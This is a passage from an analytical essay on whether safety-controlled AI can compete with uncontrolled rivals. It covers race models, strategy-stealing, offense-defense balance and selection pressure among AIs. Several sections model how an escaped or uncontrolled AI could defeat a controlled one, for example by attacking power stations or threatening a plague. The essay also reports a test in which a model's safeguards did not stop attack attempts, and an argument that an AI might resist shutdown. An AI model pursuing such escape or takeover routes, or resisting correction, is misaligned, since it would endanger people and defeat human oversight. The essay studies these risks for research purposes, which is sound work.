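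Some reports make the gap sound much smaller because they give it as a percentage, and a few per cent can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Some tests are also now too easy to separate the best models. On a set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9%, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

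Estimates in months also depend on the method. Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 index points. It also reported that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take nearly seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at irregular intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. Analysts have to compare the follower with the next model above or below it, or compare smooth trend lines. All these comparisons omit models that developers haven't released.

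The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls on chips, weaker domestic hardware and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

American developers also seem to have had much more computing power for individual models. Epoch AI estimates the total number of calculations that went into training some of them:

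| Model | Country | Released | Training computing (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for the first three models speculative, and the figures describe single models from 2025, not a country's total supply of chips. If the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI could have used half of GPT-5's computing for control and still trained it with nearly eight times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. But Kimi came within 5 points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the computing, so a large advantage in computing produces a surprisingly small lead.

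American developers have so far kept their lead despite their safety measures. If those measures had slowed them by 10% more than their Chinese rivals, a seven-month lead would have shrunk by 3.6 months over three years. Estimates of the lead are too noisy to rule out a loss of that size, and extra computing power may have offset some of the slowdown. But a much larger slowdown would probably have been visible by now.

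Applying the rule that t must be less than m/M gives a rough idea of how much more drag a leader could bear:

| Head start | Rival is 1 year from the decisive level | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 7 months | 58% | 29% | 12% |
| 9 months | 75% | 38% | 15% |

A leader with a few months' advantage can therefore stay ahead under a moderate handicap for a year or two, but not indefinitely. Nobody knows which column applies, because nobody knows what level of capability would be decisive or whether one exists.

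### When attack is cheaper than defence

All these calculations treat the more capable side as the winner. But a weaker side may win a fight if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

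Their cyberattack model concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found it. If there are N flaws, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. When each finds 90, the number drops back to 9, because the defender has found nearly everything.

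The model also shows how small an attacker can be. To expect one usable flaw, it must find N/(N − D) flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds (of 100) | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one it can use |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 |
| 76 | 4.2 |
| 95 | 20 |
| 99 | 100 |

Suppose control reduces the defender's effort by 20%, so that it finds 76 flaws instead of 95. An attacker would then need only about an eighteenth of the defender's strength to expect to find a usable flaw, down from about a fifth. A handicap that would take years to decide a growth race could matter almost immediately to a defender that relies on finding nearly every flaw.

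Similarly, a defender on land has to guard its whole border, while an attacker can concentrate on one place. In an example from Garfinkel and Dafoe, there are ten possible points of attack, each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. A defender with four units can post only 0.4 at each point, so an attacker with one unit can break through. Once the defender has five units, that attack fails.

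Missile defence may never reach this stage. Suppose a ship fires three interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. A missile then gets through 2.7% of the time. Ten missiles produce an average of 0.27 hits on the ship and 100 missiles produce 2.7, so the ship is in more danger if both sides grow at the same rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fill the air with enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

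AI makes this kind of growth much easier, because copying software costs far less than raising an army. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searches for software flaws to help attackers at first, and defenders later if they could find most flaws faster than programmers created new ones. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits sooner, though it also has to repair the flaws it finds. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered nearly 90% of a set of published flaws, which is encouraging but doesn't show what share of unknown flaws such a model would find.

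History gives some reason to doubt that AI will transform the balance between offense and defense. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom do, citing death rates in wars, which show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack. The objection seems right, because nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept countries from using them on each other since 1945.

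### When could a small uncontrolled rival win?

A small rival could defeat a larger controlled AI if it found a gap in the defences of something essential, avoided being stopped, and did enough damage before the larger side recovered. Minor attacks, such as stealing a file or crashing a website, would not be enough.

Existing models can exploit weak defences. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese model on a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 did much worse against a harder target. In 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser,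 it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in about 20.

A weaker rival would have little chance in a direct attack on the best-defended system in the world, but it might find it easier to attack the power stations and chip suppliers that a controlled superintelligence depends on, or the people who direct it. An escaped AI would also have less to protect. It could abandon most of its copies, and a disease that killed its opponents would not harm it directly.

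The larger side would have advantages too. It could search for the rival, repair flaws before the rival found them, keep backups and cut off the computers the rival was using. These measures would be less effective if each response had to wait for human approval, so the operators might authorise some defensive actions beforehand, as navies do with automatic guns.

For the larger side, finding its rival quickly may matter as much as withstanding an attack. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of getting the rival caught and shut down, and otherwise the rival tries again. The rival's chance of eventually winning is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If nobody could catch it, it would almost certainly win eventually.

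The number of rivals also matters. If ten such rivals acted independently, the chance that at least one would win would be about 94%. Better defences that cut the success rate of each attempt to 1% would reduce a single rival's chance to about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the ten would win would still be 28%. A controlled AI that could beat any one rival might therefore need somebody to limit how many appeared.

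## Could a controlled superintelligence copy its rivals' strategies?

If the controlled side starts with most of the world's resources, it could do whatever its rivals do on a larger scale, so it may not need to be cleverer than they are. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would give them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want the distant future to be like.

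Suppose people and their aligned AIs hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1%. People can divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the misaligned AI has, and each group can copy that AI's strategy. If the AI invests in chip factories, so does each group. Each group should then do about as well as the AI, so the AI should still end up with about 1% of all resources.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it describes a proof that the second player in certain games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Christiano imagines an aligned AI that finds its plans by the same methods as the unaligned one, so its plans are equally good and it doesn't have to steal its rival's.

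### The symmetry argument

The 99 groups come from a theorem that Jessica Taylor, who designed the quantilizer, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The games are symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone chooses and never on who they are. Let s be the share that the AI expects from its strategy. Each human group follows the same strategy, making any random choices independently, so each also expects s. There are 100 equal shares, so

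100s = 1,

and the AI can expect only 1%, whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be.

The guarantee is weaker when people's resources don't divide evenly into groups as large as the rival:

| People's share of resources | Groups as large as the rival | Share of the future people can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | None |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

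In some games a majority can do no better than this, as a reply to Taylor pointed out. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays $1, and those who chose the less popular one share the money. Two players working together can choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, those three lose $3 in total, and if they split two and one, they still lose 50 cents in total. A careful bloc with 60% of world output might be in the same position, and one with less than half would have no guarantee.

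The theorem also assumes that the majority knows the minority's strategy and can use it. Taylor saw a difficulty with this, because the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have. A miner's plan to dig under his own hill doesn't help 99 people who own different hills. They need to copy his way of finding gold, and it isn't obvious how to work that out by watching him dig. Secrecy is less of a problem. A small group can usually spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but the 99 groups don't need to share a secret plan. Each only has to keep its choices secret within its own 1%, as the AI does.

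The symmetry depends above all on people achieving as much with each 1% of resources as the AI does, and the handicap argument is that they would achieve less. A one-off handicap would do little harm. If the AI started with 1% of resources and people were half as effective with the rest, people would still get 98% of the total. If they were a tenth as effective, they would get 91%. But if the handicap persisted, and the AI's resources grew by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, the AI would catch up with everyone else combined in about 48 years.

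### How copying could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is the alignment problem. If developers can build a very capable AI only by giving it some simple goal, such as making paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who shares that goal.

A controlled superintelligence would also have to keep people alive, which a paperclip-maker wouldn't. The paperclip-maker could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people couldn't make the same threat. They could threaten its power stations, and Christiano allows that machines may be more fragile than people because they rely on so much infrastructure. As a last resort, some people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. He thinks this is workable but that most people would be very unhappy with it.

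Protecting people is a heavier burden for a controlled AI than for one with good values of its own, because a controlled AI needs living people to direct it. An AI with good values could carry on after its makers had died or lost contact. The people directing a controlled AI must also resist manipulation. If it does whatever one person wants, an attacker can change what that person wants without harming them. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict precautions, but Christiano expects them to find that much harder to bear than physical isolation.

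Some strategies work only for agents that don't mind the consequences. Suppose 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% want the world to survive, so they can't convincingly make the same threat. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this is but can imagine it being a big problem. Copying is also useless against a successful first strike, because the victims can no longer respond.

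People may care less about the distant future than an AI does. If they spent a tenth of their resources on influencing it and the AI spent everything, the AI's share of that influence might rise from 1% to around 10%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could reduce by taxing savings. Unaligned AIs might also cooperate better than people do. Two AIs with goals that are easy to write down could agree on a compromise and pursue it together. People who hadn't decided what they wanted would instead have to agree on how to govern whatever they acquired together.

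Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to work with. Some other alignment researchers concluded from the same list that it is simply false. The list shows that copying alone is a poor defence, especially against threats and surprise attacks. But a majority has options besides copying, and Christiano says it can often stop a minority from doing something harmful.

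### Can an obedient AI plan as far ahead?

Wei Dai argued that control itself is a disadvantage, because an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. A person may not realise that a certain technology or reputation will be valuable in twenty years, whereas an unaligned AI that plans for itself may foresee this and acquire it first. Dai compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman program. You can tell that your opponent is gaining the better position, but the only remedy is to let a program of your own choose all your moves and play directly to win.

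Christiano replied that he had in mind broader wishes than starting a car company. A user could tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of that influence, and the AI could use everything it knew to do so. He also meant preferences on reflection, roughly what users would want if they understood the situation and had thought it through. Users who knew that their rivals were gathering more useful resources would want their AI to gather the same ones, so it should do that without waiting for them to work out why.

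Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to show that the AI would be safe and on much broader ones to show that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow wishes applied to one stage of training, not to the finished system. Dai also objected that an AI might resist being turned off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce corrigibility for robustness, even where they would on reflection prefer an AI without it.

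This concession matters because people must be able to shut down a controlled superintelligence even when it disagrees. In Christiano's reply, an aligned AI is competitive partly because it can act on its own judgement of what people would want. The two aims are compatible up to a point. A client can let a fund manager choose every investment and still keep the right to close the account, and his ignorance does no harm unless he closes it at the wrong moment. But a client can check his balance, and the owner of a superintelligence may not be able to tell whether the influence it has gathered is really his.

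### Values that are a disadvantage in themselves

Even if developers solve these problems and can give an AI any goal equally easily, good values might still be a disadvantage, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He assumes that people will be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers. But AIs could still compete on behalf of people's values, just as parents who can't fight can hire a guard to protect their children.

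Carlsmith separates the disadvantage of having to point an AI at a goal from any disadvantage that comes from the goal itself. Better alignment research can reduce the first, but not the disadvantage of giving up the unethical shortcuts that Kokotajlo described. A goal might also be a disadvantage if it requires refusing to exploit people, taking care that one's values don't drift, or stopping to think about whether a plan is right. Carlsmith warns against relying on the recent success of liberal societies, since about a century of evidence covers very few possible political systems.

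He also distinguishes competition that hurts everyone from competition that favours some values over others. Suppose two civilisations are racing to claim 100 star systems, and either can go faster by burning a fifth of its claimed systems as fuel. If only one does so, it claims 70. Otherwise, they claim 50 each.

| | Systems the first can use | Systems the second can use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 50 | 50 |
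| Only the first burns | 56 | 30 |
| Both burn | 40 | 40 |

Each side does better by burning, no matter what the other does, so both burn and each ends up with 40 systems instead of 50. This is worse for both, even if one wants happy people and the other wants paperclips, so both have a reason to sign an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

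Now suppose the second civilisation values only consuming resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts". A locust would gain nothing from a treaty against burning stars, because it wants to burn them. The first civilisation must then burn its own stars too or fall behind.

Locusts are an extreme case that may never be built, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly "cheat-sy" to choose whichever rival would do best against good values. But he thinks an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that wants them only for some further purpose. Competition could therefore move values towards the locust's, even if they never fully matched.

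### Would locusts win in space?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80% likely to have the advantage in space. Whoever reached a star first might need few resources to hold it, because attackers would have to bring everything with them across vast distances. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of confidence about warfare between galaxies, which seems right, since nobody has any experience of it.

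Strong defences would not protect stars that nobody had reached yet. The same commenter feared that a race to launch the first probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect. Another worry was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. Holding territory would not protect anyone if a small group could trigger it.

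Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argues that good values need not slow expansion much. He imagines a race between Locusts and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with people leading happy lives. The Eudaimonians can spread as fast as possible until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn to making lives good. Until then, their probes must carry some extra instructions. Because a probe already needs to store so much technical knowledge, Shulman guesses that these instructions would add perhaps a billionth to its data and slow its journey by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Accidents such as collisions with meteorites would affect the race far more.

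In an endless universe, even that tiny difference would eventually decide the race. But the race has an end, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach.

The Eudaimonians could also burn stars when the gain justified it. Burning one galaxy to gain two others benefits anyone who wants galaxies, but only the locusts would burn one to gain a thousandth of another. The locusts' advantage is therefore limited to trades that a patient rival would refuse. The size of that advantage depends on the physics of space travel, particularly on how much extra speed burning a galaxy provides.

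Shulman's argument also covers one kind of control. He suggests that each probe could be instructed to obey orders sent after it. Such a probe could expand at full speed unless it had to ask permission before each new journey. At a star ten light years from home, it would then wait at least 20 years for an answer. The argument assumes that good values matter only once the race is over, so it doesn't apply if winning requires deceiving or killing people.

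### Would evolution favour less constrained AI?

Something like a locust could appear without anyone wanting one if competition keeps rewarding AIs that are slightly more like it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will do this. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI development can meet them. AI systems already differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy the designs that succeed.

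Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may break the law only rarely, but it will do better whenever breaking the law gives it an advantage. Other companies notice its results and adopt it. Hendrycks expects such pressures to produce influential AIs that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves, whether or not anyone intended this. If one type of AI gained 10% on the others in every generation, it would go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. That would take animals decades or centuries, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes.

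The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Farm animals meet them too, but farmers decide which animals breed and often choose the docile ones. AI developers have even more control, because they can predict some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from competitors, and redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small random improvements. Random copying errors are also unlikely to change an AI's values much, since computers can compare several copies and correct mistakes. Fierce competition could therefore favour obedience, if customers choose obedient systems. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger.

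The comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce AIs that serve only themselves. It is a weaker answer to the concern that a company may want its AI to break the law. Domestication favours whatever the owner wants, which may not include constraints that protect everybody else. People also breed dogs to attack strangers, for example. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful.

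In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry takes natural selection more seriously than the usual argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. He calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says the usual argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His disagreement with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry is mainly about who will do the selecting. Their *Evolvable AI* contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the second, dangerous kind is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible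 damage. That principle may justify acting early, but it doesn't show that the danger is near.

### Does a handicap call for a singleton?

Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would require a singleton or something very like one, since a single country that let AIs copy themselves freely could defeat the purpose. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, notes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. One reason to favour a good one is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve.

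A handicap doesn't always create such a problem, and even when it does, a much weaker remedy may be enough.

| Source of the rival's advantage | What might be enough to deal with it |
|---|---|
| A wasteful race that every side dislikes | An agreement that each side can verify |
| A one-off handicap, when the careful side holds most resources | Nothing, or a tax on what the rival holds |
| Faster growth without end | An early division of resources, with strong defences |
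| Values that rule out a bargain, such as a locust's | A coalition that can stop anyone creating such agents |
| A small group's ability to destroy everything | Policing everywhere for as long as the danger lasts |

Something close to a singleton is clearly needed only if a small group could destroy everything. It might also be needed against locusts and faster-growing rivals, if attackers had such an advantage that no defence could hold. Even then, a coalition might be enough. Without forming a world government, a few powerful countries have helped for decades to keep most others from getting nuclear weapons, although they failed to stop North Korea. AI would be harder to contain, because software is much easier to copy than a bomb.

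How long careful developers would need this protection also matters. They might need it only until somebody found a way to control their systems without making them much less competitive. If an authority strong enough to suppress all dangerous rivals had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny in each decade, the risk would be about 2% over 20 years but nearly 40% over 500 years. People might reasonably accept such an authority temporarily but not permanently, although it might not give up its power.

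A controlled superintelligence that ruled alone would have no competitor to lose to, so the people in charge of it could check it as much as they liked. But nobody could restrain it if control failed, or restrain those people if they abused it.

Carlsmith finds the idea of suppressing competition frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who favour more control from above tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get a totalitarian one instead. Even a mild version could bring the faults of monopolies and guilds, including incompetence and an end to experiment and discovery. Suppression might also fail, because an authority that had eliminated its outside rivals would still contain competing factions and agencies, and the most ruthless of those might win. The authority would probably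 lose to any alien civilisation that had grown up under unrestrained competition, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be none to meet.

He nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least against values like the locusts'. Those limits would be more frightening the more kinds of agent they had to suppress. If only a narrow range of values gave a decisive advantage, people could prohibit those and leave everyone else free to compete. But if every scruple were a serious disadvantage, whoever enforced the limits would have to suppress almost anyone less scrupulous than themselves.

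## Does competition lead careful developers to give up constraints?

Developers can give up control of their AI even if no less constrained rival ever wins. An AI developer may drop the constraints that slow it down, just as the careful pharmacist may keep her shop by no longer checking prescriptions. The handicap only has to seem large enough to worry the people in charge, even if it is actually small.

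### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

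Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

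s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

With five fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two such teams, both choose complete safety. Halving the hostility among the five teams cuts the risk to 20%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for bitter enemies:

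| Importance of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks because they have little hope of winning otherwise. In that case, adding teams can make the race safer, as it does when µ is 10, because a weak team is less likely to win.

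When everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the best team leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can draw level only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses less safety when its lead is smaller.

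The leading American developers are almost level and can see each other's test scores, so the model implies that they should take hardly any precautions, but they clearly take some. One reason for the difference may be that safety in the model only slows a team down, without winning customers or avoiding lawsuits. The model also assumes that there is only one prize and that all teams have the same attitude to risk. It explains well why competition pushes developers towards fewer precautions, but its percentages are not forecasts.

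### When the one behind takes the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe studied two states racing to deploy a technology before they fully understand its dangers. They found that the trailing state cuts corners if it is very hostile to the leader and not too far behind. If it is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, it holds off unless it catches up.

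A calculation shows why. Suppose a laggard values its own victory at 100 and a shared disaster at 0, and that cutting corners creates a 20% chance of disaster. A very hostile laggard values the leader's victory at 10, and a moderately hostile one values it at 70. The chances of winning below are invented.

| Laggard | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it cuts corners and avoids disaster | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
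|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile, far behind | 1% | 3% | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Very hostile, close behind | 10% | 40% | 19 | 36.8 |
| Very hostile, level | 50% | 60% | 55 | 51.2 |
| Moderately hostile, close behind | 10% | 40% | 73 | 65.6 |

Only a laggard that is very hostile and close behind does better by cutting corners. Helping it catch up would make the race safer, whereas the previous model suggests that close races are more dangerous. But when a weak or less hostile laggard catches up, the danger may rise, because it now has a reason to compete.

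Stafford and his colleagues also found that safer technology can tempt states to take more risk. Suppose a state uses a cautious system with a 1% chance of disaster because the more powerful version has a 20% chance. If researchers cut that 20% to 5%, the state may switch, raising its risk from 1% to 5%. So an easier method of control doesn't guarantee more control, since a developer under pressure may use the improvement to move faster.

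### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

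Staying in a race that every company expects to lose from can be rational if a catastrophe would hurt everyone regardless of who caused it. Suppose ten companies are racing, with a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100 and a 40% chance that the winner gains 100. Even a company sure to beat the others would expect to lose 20. A company with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects to lose 56 if it stays in, and 60 if it drops out and the race remains just as dangerous. It therefore does better by staying, although all ten would be better off if nobody raced.

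This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the model, says their companies may support regulation because rules that bind everyone remove the pressure to cut corners.

In the model, acting alone can help more than the example suggests. If one company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is below a critical level and increases the risk if it is above that level.

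People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither competed. The phrase appears in the title of a report by RAND, an American research organisation, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that this description is right only if the chance of disaster is low. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to each side, losing −10 and a disaster −90, and that each is equally likely to win if both build.

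| Chance that the winner loses control | Both pause | Only we build | Only they build | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

If the probability of disaster is 5%, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. At 20%, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The change comes at a probability of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from a disaster. Here that is 10%.

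The essay is right that the game is a stag hunt, but mutual racing is stable in a stag hunt too. A side that doesn't trust the other will still build and be reluctant to accept a handicap. The threshold also depends on each side's estimate of the danger. If one side thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 2%, the second has a reason to build even if it is certain the first will pause.

### How people behave in a simulated race

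Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such ideas on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

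The two main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not behave noticeably more safely than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. In the fullest analysis, a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe had about 80% higher odds of playing unsafe next if the opponent had just played unsafe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another.

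The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Being ahead did not have this effect after a player's own unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt others, and no player was responsible for a company.

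### Exceptions for competitors

Some developers' safety policies account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower those requirements if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

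These are real conditions, and the clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't prove that it has. However, the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the rival's safeguards, so if those get weaker, the minimum falls too.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

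One reason is that a company that pauses alone will fall behind. The other is that its pause won't make the world safer if everyone else carries on, which would give even a company that didn't mind losing a reason to continue. Either way, a developer known for caution gave up a constraint because of what its rivals were doing, and this is the clearest example so far of what the models predict. Amodei did write in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so the company has not given up every constraint.

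### A customer that penalised constraints

Pressure can come from customers as well as competitors. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

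Anthropic's constraints evidently hurt it here, and a developer with fewer objections would have avoided the dispute. However, those constraints limited what the customer could do with the AI. They had little to do with whether people could correct it or shut it down, and a military has strong reasons to want an AI that obeys orders.

The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Pentagon was therefore objecting to Anthropic having that control. A developer that keeps the power to restrain its AI after selling it may lose buyers who want that power for themselves. This could be a serious handicap in military markets, even if the control did not make the AI less capable.

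Anthropic had not given in as of November, and went to court instead. Companies apparently don't always drop a constraint when one large customer objects, although a smaller company with fewer other customers might have found it much harder to refuse.

### The call to pace the frontier

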